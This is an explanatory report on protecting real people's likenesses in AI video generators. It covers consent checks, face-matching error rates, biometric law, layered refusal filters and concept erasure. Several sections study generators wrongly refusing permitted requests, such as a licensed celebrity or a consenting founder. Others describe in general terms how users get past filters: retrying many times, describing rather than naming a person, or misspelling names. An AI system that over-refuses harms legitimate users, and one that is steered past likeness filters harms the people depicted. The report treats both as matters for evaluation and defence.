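A generator that could identify each user's purpose could refuse only the harmful requests. Simple consent checks would also reduce the rule's burden on honest users, who could verify consent and still get their video. But a simple check may be weak, as Reality Defender's test suggests. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher whom Ostrovsky interviewed, favours requiring users to sign in with verified identification so that authorities can trace abuse. He acknowledges that users would lose their anonymity.

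Suppose a woman uploads a picture of her parents, brother and grandmother, and asks for a clip of them laughing and waving. The generator can assess what the clip will show but not how she will use it, and this clip would be hard to misuse. A clip of her brother saying that he has lost his passport and needs money looks just as innocent, but someone could use it to defraud his parents. OpenAI's *System Card* acknowledges that some deceptive content depends on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. The content of a clip is therefore some evidence of the likely harm, but not enough to rule harm out.

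Checking consent is also harder than the one-minute estimate suggests, because all four relatives have to complete the check. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, all four will complete it only about 41 per cent of the time. For a silent clip of people waving, it seems better to accept the user's word, as Sora eventually did, than to refuse. The generator could still require verification before it makes anyone speak.

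A photograph taken at a football match might show 200 recognisable people. The user can't ask them all to complete a check, and if he claims to have everyone's permission, he is almost certainly wrong. But refusing all such pictures would block many harmless holiday videos. The generator could instead blur the background faces or replace them with invented ones. If the user picks out one spectator and asks for a video of him throwing a bottle, that spectator becomes the subject, and the generator should require his consent as if he were alone in the picture.

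A liveness check can show that a six-year-old is in front of the camera, but she can't give meaningful consent to a replica. A parent might consent for her, but the generator would have to verify that this adult is her parent, which is much harder than checking a face. Google avoids the problem by limiting avatars to adults and telling account holders not to let minors record themselves. OpenAI applied tighter limits when its classifiers detected a possible minor, which also affected some adults who look young. Refusal is still a sensible default when consent is this hard to verify, because the child can't protect herself and a mistake could affect her for years.

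A person can pass an identity check and still have consented under pressure. Suppose a manager tells an employee that everyone on the team is making an avatar for training videos. She doesn't want one but is afraid to say no. She will pass any identity check because she is using her own identity, and the record could later make it harder for her to show that she didn't agree freely. According to Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026), administrators can manage or disable avatars in Google's workplace video editor, but that leaves the decision with her employer. She could delete the avatar later, but her manager might notice. Letting her approve each video would limit what she could be pressured into at once, though her manager could pressure her each time.

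## Matching a generated face to a real person

A consent check establishes that a person has agreed to appear in generated videos. The service must still recognise that person in later uploads and notice when a photograph or finished clip shows somebody who never agreed. Face recognition software makes very few errors on good photographs, but many more when it compares each face with a long list of people. The main public tests use real photographs and footage rather than generated video.

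### From a face to a score

The software finds each face in the picture and aligns it, usually by rotating and scaling it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions. A neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

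Software commonly compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b, this is a·b / (|a||b|). The software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. A result of 1 means the embeddings point in exactly the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

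As a simplified example, suppose the software represents each face with three numbers: (0.6, 0.8, 0) for an actor's photograph, (0.8, 0.6, 0) for a frame from a generated clip and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for a stranger's photograph. Each vector has length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The actor and the frame score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the actor and the stranger score 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the software matches the actor to the frame but not to the stranger.

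The operator of a face recognition system chooses the threshold, the score above which two faces count as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests of face recognition software, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) cautions against reading the scores as probabilities. Each developer uses its own scale. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Grother, a NIST researcher, gives the scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent program gave 6803.72 and another gave 0.4118, and both were strong matches. A program from 2014 gave 0.562, which was too low to count as a match on its own scale.

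### One person or everyone on a list

Verification compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when ByteDance compares a film-maker's new picture of an actor with the one from the actor's liveness check. A search compares a face with everyone in a gallery, the set of people whose embeddings the service holds. A generator that refuses to depict particular people needs a search, because a user who uploads an actor's photograph doesn't have to say who it shows.

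Verification works well even with software that is not among the best. NIST's March 2026 update covers more than 350 algorithms, and the one ranked 112th on border-crossing photographs failed to match 1.08 per cent of pairs showing the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Its threshold allowed one false match in a million comparisons, about the rate Apple claims for Face ID.

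Searches can also be very accurate. In 2023 the leading algorithm correctly matched 99.88 per cent of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Grother says a search succeeds every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the gallery picture isn't too old, the new image has few quality problems and nobody has manipulated it. Any generated clip arguably fails the last condition.

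Old gallery pictures are a particular problem for people who were enrolled when young. Searches with one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose gallery pictures had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

### How false matches multiply

Let f be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly calls a match, and let N be the number of people in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, someone who is not in the gallery has probability (1 − f)^N of matching no one in it. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about Nf when Nf is small.

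Grother gives the example of a casino that keeps the faces of 500 known cheats and uses software that wrongly matches two different people's faces once in a million comparisons. The software will match about 1 in 2,000 innocent visitors to a cheat, or about five a day if 10,000 people visit daily.

| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match, f = 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of a false match, f = 1 in 100,000 |
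|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A gallery of 10,000 famous people is therefore workable. A gallery of ten million would still leave out most private people, and nearly every face outside it would match somebody in it. To bring the chance of such a false match back down to 1 per cent, f would have to be about one in a billion, and a threshold that strict would miss more of the people in the gallery.

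The formula does not fit every product. Grother notes that for some algorithms the false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. Comparisons are also not independent, because someone with a common-looking face may match several listed people while others match nobody. False matches therefore affect fewer people than the formula predicts, but affect them repeatedly.

For example, a generator might receive a million requests, each showing one face, and search for each face in a gallery of 10,000 people, with a false match rate f of one in a million per comparison. If 2 per cent of the requests show someone in the gallery and the search catches 95 per cent of those, the generator correctly refuses 19,000 requests and misses 1,000. It also wrongly refuses about 9,750 of the other 980,000, so about a third of its refusals are errors.

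These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a real generator. If listed people appeared in 0.2 per cent of requests instead of 2 per cent, about 84 per cent of refusals would be errors.

Group pictures increase the chance of a false match because each face needs its own search. With the same gallery, the chance is about 5 per cent for a family photograph with five unlisted faces and 86 per cent for a football crowd with 200 recognisable faces.

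A service can avoid some of these errors by using other evidence to narrow the search. If the prompt names an actor, the service can compare the finished frames with that actor alone, so the chance of a false match falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

Human reviewers could also check possible matches. At two minutes each, the 28,750 refusals in the example would take about 958 hours to review. According to Grother, people are also much worse than software at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when tired or hurried. However, reviewers can read the prompt, which the embedding does not include.

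### Who is matched wrongly

False match rates differ greatly by age, sex and region of birth. NIST measures this by comparing pictures of different people from the same group at a fixed threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used country of birth as a rough proxy for race, for countries that had seen less long-distance immigration.

Grother reports false match rates for a 2023 algorithm with a nominal rate of 3 in 100,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

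A generator's gallery might include 50 Nigerian women over 65. With this algorithm and threshold, another woman from the same group who uploads her own photograph has about a 50 per cent chance of matching one of them, if the comparisons are independent, and might find the generator almost unusable. A young Polish man compared with 50 listed men like him has about a 0.3 per cent chance of a match and might never notice a problem.

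Better photographs do not remove these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the differences arise when an algorithm generally gives higher similarity scores to pairs of faces from one group, which can happen if its training data include too few people from that group. The low false match rates of some Chinese algorithms on Chinese faces fit this explanation.

Searches show similar gaps. With one algorithm, NIST found that searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned false matches about 200 times as often as the same searches for European women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, but that difference in numbers might explain a factor of three or four, not 200. With another algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was no more than three times the rate for European women.

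A service can therefore reduce the unfairness considerably by choosing its software well. Setting a separate threshold for each group would be harder, because the service would first have to guess which group the person in the picture belongs to.

Misses depend more on picture quality. NIST notes that underexposing dark skin or overexposing fair skin makes the software more likely to miss a true match. A generated scene lit by a candle or a stage spotlight could have the same effect.

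The harm from a false match depends on how the match is used. By March 2026, at least nine people in the United States were known to have been wrongfully arrested after face recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Wrongly refusing to generate a video does far less harm, but the harm would grow if the service also suspended the user's account or called the police.

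### Faces that turn and drift

In the tests described in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), algorithms could follow a face through a video, pick the clearest frames and combine several embeddings. Searching every frame separately would be a mistake, because each frame is another chance for a false match. A 30-second clip at 24 frames a second has 720 frames, although neighbouring frames are too alike to count as independent.

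Face recognition still misses many people in real footage. At a self-boarding gate, where passengers approach the camera one by one, the best algorithm's miss rate fell from 9 per cent in 2015 to zero in 2024. For television footage of celebrities, it fell from 62 to 20 per cent, with only 935 people in the gallery. A generator's developer would probably list celebrities first, so missing a fifth of them is a serious weakness. Hom and colleagues attribute the misses to turned heads and to gallery pictures taken in uncontrolled conditions. The developer might reduce them by enrolling clearer pictures from several angles.

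Software has improved a lot at recognising people from the side. ROC (2024), a company that sells face recognition, reports that several algorithms ranked the right person first about 95 per cent of the time when matching profile and frontal mugshots in a database of 1.6 million. Automatic refusal is harder, because the right person must also score above the threshold.

Grother shows that turned heads raise false matches as well as misses. Very small faces also risk false matches, because two different people can get a high match score when one picture measures only 32 by 24 pixels. Ignoring faces below a minimum size would be sensible, though the generator would then miss some people in the background.

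The face in a generated clip may also stop resembling the person partway through. Most of the evidence comes from developers who use face recognition to measure how well their generators preserve a likeness. Wang and colleagues checked their likeness scores with a second recognition network, CurricularFace, which also gave Kling a higher average score than Vidu (0.447 to 0.293). This agreement suggests that such networks can measure resemblance in generated faces. But the team did not set a threshold or search a gallery, so we cannot work out from the averages how many clips a filter would miss.

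An average can also hide a clear match. Suppose the threshold for a match is 0.45, and a clip scores 0.60 in the half where the actor faces the camera and 0.20 in the half where he looks away. A filter would miss him if it used the average, 0.40, instead of the score from the clearest frames.

Some generators, including the one by Xie and colleagues, use a face-recognition network to describe the reference photograph. If the filter uses the same network, its scores may overstate how much the generated face looks like the person to human viewers. Checking with a second, unrelated network would reduce this risk.

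Stylised faces are even harder to match, because networks trained on photographs may give a low match score to a drawing that any fan would recognise. These misses matter more under New York's law, which can cover a recognisable cartoon in an advertisement, than under the NO FAKES Act, which would exclude cartoons.

### Matching voices

Voice matching follows the same steps as face matching. Software computes an embedding from a few seconds of speech and compares it with the embeddings of enrolled speakers. It could detect an animated bear that speaks in an actor's cloned voice. Music, background noise, shouting and very short lines make the comparison harder. If several people talk, the software must first separate their voices.

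If the false match rate f for voices were, for illustration, 1 in 10,000, a voice not in a gallery of 10,000 people would have a 63 per cent chance of matching someone in it. A voice search therefore needs a short list or very accurate software. Requiring the face and the voice to match the same person would prevent most false matches, but it would let the bear through.

A high score also can't prove copying, because two voices can sound alike without one being a copy of the other. For that reason, it would not settle David Greene's dispute with Google over the synthetic host "Charlie".

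### Why private people are missing

The dental hygienist whose photograph a man turned into a sexual video is unlikely to be in any generator's gallery. A company has little reason to add her before someone misuses her picture, and it would need a photograph of her to add her. Collecting everyone's photographs from the web would invade the privacy of millions, and the resulting gallery would produce too many false matches to be used for refusing requests automatically.

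A person could choose to enrol their face with the company that runs a video generator, so that it can block videos of them. The company would have to check that the face was their own, since otherwise anyone could block videos of somebody else. Enrolling would also give the company a lasting way to recognise them. A face embedding can find a person in any picture that the same software processes, whereas the hash that StopNCII computes from a video finds copies of that video. If the embedding were stolen, the person could not change their face as they would change a password. They would also have to enrol with every generator separately, or trust a shared database that would be an even more attractive target for thieves.

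### Biometric privacy law

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws on biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data, and may not sell it. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are greater. A company that negligently enrolled 10,000 Illinois residents without permission could therefore owe $10 million.

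People who enrol themselves can sign a release, but a search also computes embeddings for other people in the uploads, such as a user's grandmother, who have not signed one. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a man who did not use Facebook sued because it had computed temporary "face signatures" from his friends' photographs of him to compare with its users' faces. A federal appeals court rejected his claim, holding that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover these signatures because they could not identify him. The operator of a generator that immediately discards unmatched embeddings could make the same argument, but its case would be weaker if it kept them.

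Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a photograph counts as biometric data only when a company processes it with technology that can uniquely identify the person. The regulation forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The company can rely on consent for people who ask to join a gallery, but it would need another exception for the grandmother or for a politician it lists without asking.

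The EU's AI Act also bans systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security camera footage. The ban has no exception for databases meant to protect the people in them. A generator avoids some of these difficulties if it only needs to detect that a face is present, for example to enforce a rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph.

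## Refusing requests inside a video generator

A face match indicates only who is probably in a picture. Companies that run video generators combine face matching with checks on the words of the request, the finished clip and the user's past behaviour to decide whether to fulfil a request. Each check can catch requests the others miss, but also adds false refusals.

### One request, six checks

Suppose the owner of a mattress shop sends a video generator a photograph of an actor, with a prompt that names the actor and asks for a video of him recommending the shop's mattresses.

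The simplest check searches the prompt for names on a list and refuses the request if it finds one. It stops the shop owner immediately, but it also stops a plumber called Daniel Craig who wants a video about his own business. A name list also protects only the people on it. Public figures had to fill out a form if they didn't want to appear in pictures made by ChatGPT's image generator, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025).

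The list misses a prompt that describes the actor without naming him. A language model or a trained classifier can read the whole prompt, estimate how likely it is to break a written policy, and refuse above some threshold. It may recognise the actor from the description, and it may let the plumber's request through because the context shows which Daniel Craig he means. When it refuses wrongly, the request is typically a harmless one on a sensitive subject. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of requests and 44 per cent of those about race. The refused prompts included neutral ones about a nationality or a religious community. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture for only 0.3 per cent, so a generator can answer nearly all such requests.

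Some services rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it. A language model replaces the actor's name with a general description, such as "a man in his fifties", and the generator makes a video of a stranger. This works when the face would have come from the model's training, but not when the user has uploaded a photograph. The plumber may also get a video of a stranger and not learn why. Refusal statistics miss this kind of error. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) counted refusals from the error codes each service returned, but a silent rewrite returns a picture and no error code.

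The next check examines the uploaded photograph. It may reject any realistic face, reject only children's faces, or search a gallery of prominent people. A gallery search can identify a prominent person whatever the prompt says, but it can't establish whether that person agreed to be depicted. *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post by Xerost on Google's developer forum, describes a business that had a licence from a famous artist for AI-generated video. Google's filter still rejected the artist's photograph before generation began.

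Other customers report refusals that are harder to explain. Ousmane_wodi says in *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1* that Google's video generator Veo refused pictures of a company's founder, who had consented. Xorax says in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 (Vertex AI)* that Veo refused wholly synthetic avatars as likenesses of real people. *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard* reports that Veo rejected the starting picture for an advertisement in which a grandfather and grandson walk through a forest, although Google's own image model had generated the picture. These are customers' own accounts, and they show what kinds of false refusal occur but not how often.

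After a clip is generated, classifiers can examine sampled frames and a transcript of the speech. For Sora 2, OpenAI also used a reasoning model trained on its content policies, which could block a finished video that the prompt checks had missed. Output checks can catch a face that the prompt didn't request. But a transcript doesn't show whose voice was used, so a cloned voice reading harmless words would pass. Catching it would require voice matching. The typical false refusal is of a clip in which an invented character happens to look like somebody famous.

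The last check is on the account, which the service can suspend if the user keeps triggering refusals or other people report their videos. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden video has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting past all the other checks. Someone who can try 50 times has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the service suspends the account after five refusals, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, unless the user opens another account. But a user whose own face falsely matches a listed celebrity will also reach five refusals quickly. OpenAI combined automated detection with human review on Sora, told users about penalties and let them respond, which would have given such a user a chance to explain.

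### What companies document

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* lists the codes that Veo's error messages carry for filter categories such as "Celebrity", "Child" and "Sexual". The celebrity filter rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people. If a customer receives fewer videos than requested, a filter has blocked the rest after generation.

Developers can also use a setting called personGeneration to exclude people, allow only adults or allow everyone. For Veo 3 and 3.1, customers in the European Union, Britain, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa can choose only the adults-only option, according to a reply to matstops in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*. The setting controls whether people appear in a video, not whose faces they have. Allowing everyone doesn't guarantee that Veo will depict a child, because Google must separately approve the customer's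 project. That may explain the grandfather advertisement, whose maker had chosen to allow everyone.

Google's newer Gemini Omni models both generate and edit video, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ranked first on both Arena video leaderboards in November 2026, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. For version 1.1, Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* says users can't upload or edit images of "certain recognizable people", and that filters check both prompts and finished videos. It doesn't define "certain", so a developer can't tell in advance whether a local politician or a retired athlete counts.

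Google avoids some risks by leaving features out. According to the same documentation, users can't edit voices or add dialogue to an uploaded clip of someone talking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) says that the model can change people's speech but that Google is restricting this for now. Removing a feature also blocks legitimate uses, but it should very rarely miss a harmful request because no classifier has to judge each one. The model card mentions "production filters" and adversarial testing, but it gives no figures for how often the filters miss a likeness or wrongly refuse one.

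The clearest current statement on xAI's Grok is the company's acceptable use policy of 14 August 2026, which forbids users from "undressing or nudifying real persons" and from altering a real person's likeness to put them in a sexual context, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). The policy gives xAI grounds to ban someone, but it does not establish which checks Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, runs on a request.

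Sora 2 had a fuller published description than any of these, though OpenAI closed the app in April. It scanned prompts, frames, transcripts and written descriptions of the finished scene. OpenAI reported in March that Sora 2 also blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists. The design may matter again, because DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI seemed about to restart Sora.

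### What Sora 2's percentages measure

OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters with thousands of prompts that testers wrote to provoke forbidden videos. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that complied with every request, graded the results, and measured how the production filters handled them. "not_unsafe" is the share of unsafe content that the filters blocked, and "not_overrefuse" measures how well they avoided blocking harmless content.

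| Sexual content | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content let through |
|---|---|---|
| Using a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |

At these rates, the filters on finished videos would miss 16 of every 1,000 unsafe videos that use a likeness and block 24 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Both scores are better when the video uses a likeness. A stricter threshold alone would not explain that, because it would also have blocked more harmless videos. The test videos with likenesses may have been easier to classify.

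The figures are weak evidence of how well Sora recognised people, because a filter can block a video of an actor for being sexual without identifying him. The unauthorised videos of Bryan Cranston would have counted in either row only if they were sexual.

The test was harder than everyday use in one respect, since most users don't write prompts designed to defeat the filters. It may have been easier in another, because OpenAI used its testers' findings to tune the filters and also drew the test prompts from such testing. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores would overstate how well the filters handle new attempts. OpenAI still uses similar tests. For the image generator covered in *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, it ran its whole safety system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures.

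### Independent tests

Hoag and colleagues at Sony tested requests for famous people, characters and logos on 14 image generators. CJR reported that the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show public figures at a protest. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested requests to change sensitive attributes of people's faces in photographs.

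| Test | Requests | What the systems refused | Judge of resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoag and colleagues, March 2026 | 1,809 prompts, including 414 about 46 celebrities | Across all prompts: about 50% for Amazon's Titan, about 1% for each hosted Stability AI model, none for three open-weight models | An AI model |
| Tow Center, October 2025 | 15 public figures at a protest | Sora refused anyone who had not opted in, ChatGPT about half, Meta AI one, Grok none | Not stated |
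| *Physiognomy Revisited* | Edits of 100 real faces | Gemini 2.75%, GPT 21.25% | Not reported |

Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters asked Grok and its competitors for sexualised edits. Grok made most of the requested edits, and its competitors made none. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

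In *Physiognomy Revisited*, GPT refused requests to make someone look "gay" at a different rate than requests to make them look "straight", so its refusals depended partly on the requested attribute and not only on the presence of a real face.

Refusal rates alone don't show which system is best. A video of a politician at a protest may be satire or commentary that a company wants to allow. CJR reports that Google loosened its policy on public figures in October 2025. Gemini then made realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo because the policy had changed, not because a filter had failed. A system can also accept a request but fail to depict the person. Grok and Meta AI both accepted requests to depict Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but neither produced an accurate likeness.

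The Tow Center's sample was also small. A generator that refused all 15 requests might still let through as many as 18 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. Sora's good result in October 2025 is therefore compatible with the videos of Cranston that users made the same autumn.

In the larger Sony test, refusals depended heavily on whether the prompt named its subject. Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's two models refused about 80 per cent of prompts that did. Most of the prompts they did not refuse were for logos, so they refused almost every prompt that named a celebrity or character. When prompts only described the subject, the 14 models refused 7 to 8 per cent on average, and 27 to 28 per cent of the prompts produced something recognisable. Adding a long description to a prompt that named the subject made little difference. Hoag and colleagues note that a language model wrote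 the descriptions, which may have made refusals more likely than descriptions written by people would have.

These averages include characters and logos, which the models depicted more readily than people. Celebrity prompts had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories but by far the lowest rate of recognisable results. The team shows 56 outcomes for Daniel Craig: 7 refusals, 19 pictures in which the judge recognised somebody or something, and 30 in which it recognised nothing. Silent rewriting could explain some of those 30, as could the models never having learned his face well.

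The judge, an AI model called Qwen3-VL, had to decide whether a picture contained any recognisable celebrity, character or logo without knowing the intended subject. It judged 67.7 per cent of the 14,809 pictures that people had labelled correctly. Its published scores imply that it reported a recognisable subject in about 86 per cent of the pictures that showed their intended subject, but also in nearly half of those that did not, though some of these may have shown a different famous subject. The share of recognisable results may therefore be too high, but the refusal rates don't depend on the judge.

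Hoag and colleagues did not test misspelled names, languages other than English or altered reference photographs. Each probably causes some misses. An exact name list can't match a misspelling, and an altered face may score below the match threshold. Google says it has evaluated Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash only in English, so its documentation provides no evidence that the filters work as well in Hindi or Arabic. None of this establishes how often such requests succeed.

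Refusal rates can vary as much among video generators as among image generators. For *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, the Anti-Defamation League gave four video generators 50 prompts involving hateful or extremist content. Sora 2 refused 30, Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra refused 2, and the original Sora refused none. The prompts concerned hate, not likeness, so the results don't show which generator best protects real people. But the difference between Sora and Sora 2 suggests that results for one version of a generator are weak evidence about the next.

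### When several checks miss the same person

A forbidden video reaches the user only if every check misses it. Suppose a generator receives 1,000 forbidden requests, of which its prompt checks alone would miss 200 and its frame checks alone would miss 150. If the two fail independently, both miss 3 per cent of the requests (0.20 × 0.15), so about 30 videos get through.

Suppose 100 of the requests show private people who are in neither the name list nor the face gallery, so both checks miss all 100. Among the other 900 requests, the prompt checks miss 100 and the frame checks miss 50. If those failures are independent, about 6 requests get past both. In total, about 106 videos get through, more than three times as many as before, although neither check has become less accurate.

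The overall miss rate is the share of requests that the prompt checks miss, multiplied by the share of those requests that the frame checks also miss. In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.53, or 0.106. If a company publishes only a separate miss rate for each check, readers can't calculate the overall rate, which is the most important figure.

Checks on prompts and frames can both miss private people, and they may also both miss a celebrity if they use the same AI model and it doesn't recognise that person. Checks that rely on different evidence are less likely to fail together. For example, a rule against sexualising any uploaded photograph doesn't rely on the name list or the face gallery.

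Adding checks can increase false refusals, because a permitted request has to pass every check. If four checks each wrongly refuse 3 per cent of permitted requests and their errors are independent, the generator refuses about 11 per cent of them. If all four wrongly refuse the same requests, it refuses only 3 per cent. A company that adds a very different check may catch many more forbidden videos, but should expect more complaints from honest users.

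### What a refusal standard would have to specify

OpenAI, the Tow Center, and Hoag and colleagues each chose their own people, prompts and measures, and none tested against a refusal standard set by an outside body. NIST's face recognition tests are a useful precedent because they report false matches and misses at a stated threshold, but they don't measure whether a generator refuses the right requests.

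A standard would have to define which people it covers. A generator that refuses 99 per cent of requests for film stars may refuse almost none for private individuals, and a single average would hide this difference. Testers could recruit private volunteers who supply their own photographs, and report the results for these volunteers separately from those for public figures. They would also need to specify which uses of a likeness the generator should refuse, since otherwise a generator whose rules allow political satire would be marked down for producing it.

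Judging resemblance is harder. Face recognition software gives repeatable scores but can miss a likeness that the person's friends would recognise. Strangers can compare a clip with a photograph but may not recognise the person's voice or walk. For private volunteers, it seems best to ask people who know them whether they recognise anyone in the clip, without naming the volunteer first. Testers could use software for larger samples after checking how often its results match those people's answers.

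The standard should require testers to report both the share of forbidden requests a generator misses and the share of permitted requests it refuses. If only misses counted, a generator could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The permitted requests should include difficult cases, such as people who share a celebrity's name, synthetic characters, and users who upload their own faces. To support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that a generator misses fewer than 1 per cent of forbidden requests, testers need about 300 attempts with no misses. They would need another 300 for each group or language for which the company makes the same claim.

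A fixed list of prompts becomes less informative once companies have tuned their filters on it. Testers should also be able to try something else after a refusal, as a determined user would, and report how often they succeed within a set number of attempts. They could share the details of successful attempts privately with the company and publish the success rates and the general kind of failure.

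Finally, a standard should require a way to appeal. Google Cloud's description of its celebrity filter mentions an allowlist, but the forum reply to Ousmane_wodi says there is probably no programme for disabling the block and suggests contacting a sales representative. Xerost received similar advice. Both cases seem easy to resolve if the artist and the founder are willing to help. Each could complete a liveness check and confirm the permitted uses. The filter could then accept that face for that customer and still refuse it for everyone else.

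## Erasing people from models and protecting photographs

A filter can stop a service from delivering a video of Daniel Craig, but the model behind it can still make one. If the filter misses a request, or someone runs the model without it, his face appears. Concept erasure tries to remove the model's ability to produce his face from his name by changing the model's weights or its internal activity. Users may not notice the difference between erasure and a filter that silently rewrites their prompts.

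### Training a model to forget a face

The most direct way to keep a face out of a model is to remove the person's pictures from the training data and retrain the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EraseSAE*, call this impractical because it needs so much computing power. Erasure methods instead alter a model that has already been trained.

A basic method runs classifier-free guidance in reverse. Guidance normally pushes a video from u, the model's estimate with an empty prompt, towards and past c, its estimate with the user's prompt. To erase Craig, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, which supplies u and c with his name as the prompt, and trains a second copy. Training minimises ‖e − [u − η(c − u)]‖², where e is the second copy's estimate for the same prompt and η sets the strength of the erasure. For example, if u is 1 and c is 3 in one dimension, and η = 1,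 the target for e is −1. His name then moves the video away from his face by as much as it used to move it closer.

A gentler method teaches the model to treat a person's name as a more general term. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses "celebrity" for this when it erases lists of 10 and 50 famous people at once. The longer list includes Bryan Cranston, whom early Sora users depicted without his permission. But a large model may have learned the faces of far more than 50 people.

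Erasing one person from a model can also damage its pictures of other people, because the model uses many of the same internal components for every face. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures this damage with a score called FID, which is 0 if two sets of pictures have the same statistics and rises as they diverge. When an earlier method erased Bruce Lee from an image model, pictures of Tom Cruise scored 13.11 and pictures of Marilyn Monroe scored 6.68. The paper's own method reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, with scores of 5.89 and 3.29.

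### Finding the features for one person

Each number inside a neural network usually helps represent many things, which makes it hard to remove one face cleanly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set, where each feature ideally represents only one thing. EraseSAE, published in September 2026, applies this idea to video generators. Part of its autoencoder represents the scene, and another part has a separate group of features for each person on the list.

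The system finds the features that matter for a person by comparing videos that show the person with videos that don't. Let μ be a feature's average activity when the person appears, and b its highest average for the background or anyone else on the list. Apart from a small constant, the feature's score is μ log(μ/b), or 0 if b is larger than μ. A feature with μ = 2 and b = 0.5 scores about 2.8. One with μ = 2 and b = 1.9 scores only 0.1, because it responds almost as strongly to the background or another person on the list.

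While the model generates a video, the chosen features show where the person is starting to appear. EraseSAE steers only those regions towards a safe alternative.

The team tested it on two open-weight video models, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo, with 200 prompts each for Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift. They judged the results with Giphy's celebrity detector, a program that recognises famous faces.

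| How often the detector recognised | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|
| The five people before erasure | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| The erased person | 8.0% | 19.2% |
| The other four after one erasure | 58.6% | 61.5% |

The other four kept about 92 per cent of their original recognition rate on both models. An earlier method, VideoEraser, cut recognition of Trump to 3 per cent on CogVideoX-5B, but its average for people it was not meant to erase was only 52.1 per cent.

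On HunyuanVideo, the detector still recognised the erased person nearly one time in five, which is too often for a developer to rely on erasure alone. Even before erasure, the detector failed to recognise the requested person about a third of the time, either because the model drew the face badly or because the detector missed it. If the detector also missed faces after erasure, the method would look more successful than it was, and human viewers might recognise the person more often.

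Five people are also too few to show what happens to the model's depictions of everyone else. Han and Li (2026) ran a larger retention test in *ForceForget*, published in June, although their method removes nudity rather than people. They used the altered image model to generate 25 pictures of each of 110 celebrities, 2,750 in all, and checked them with the same Giphy detector. It recognised the right person in 90.7 per cent of the pictures, the second-best result among the methods compared. Two other methods largely failed to produce the celebrities, although they were meant to remove only nudity.

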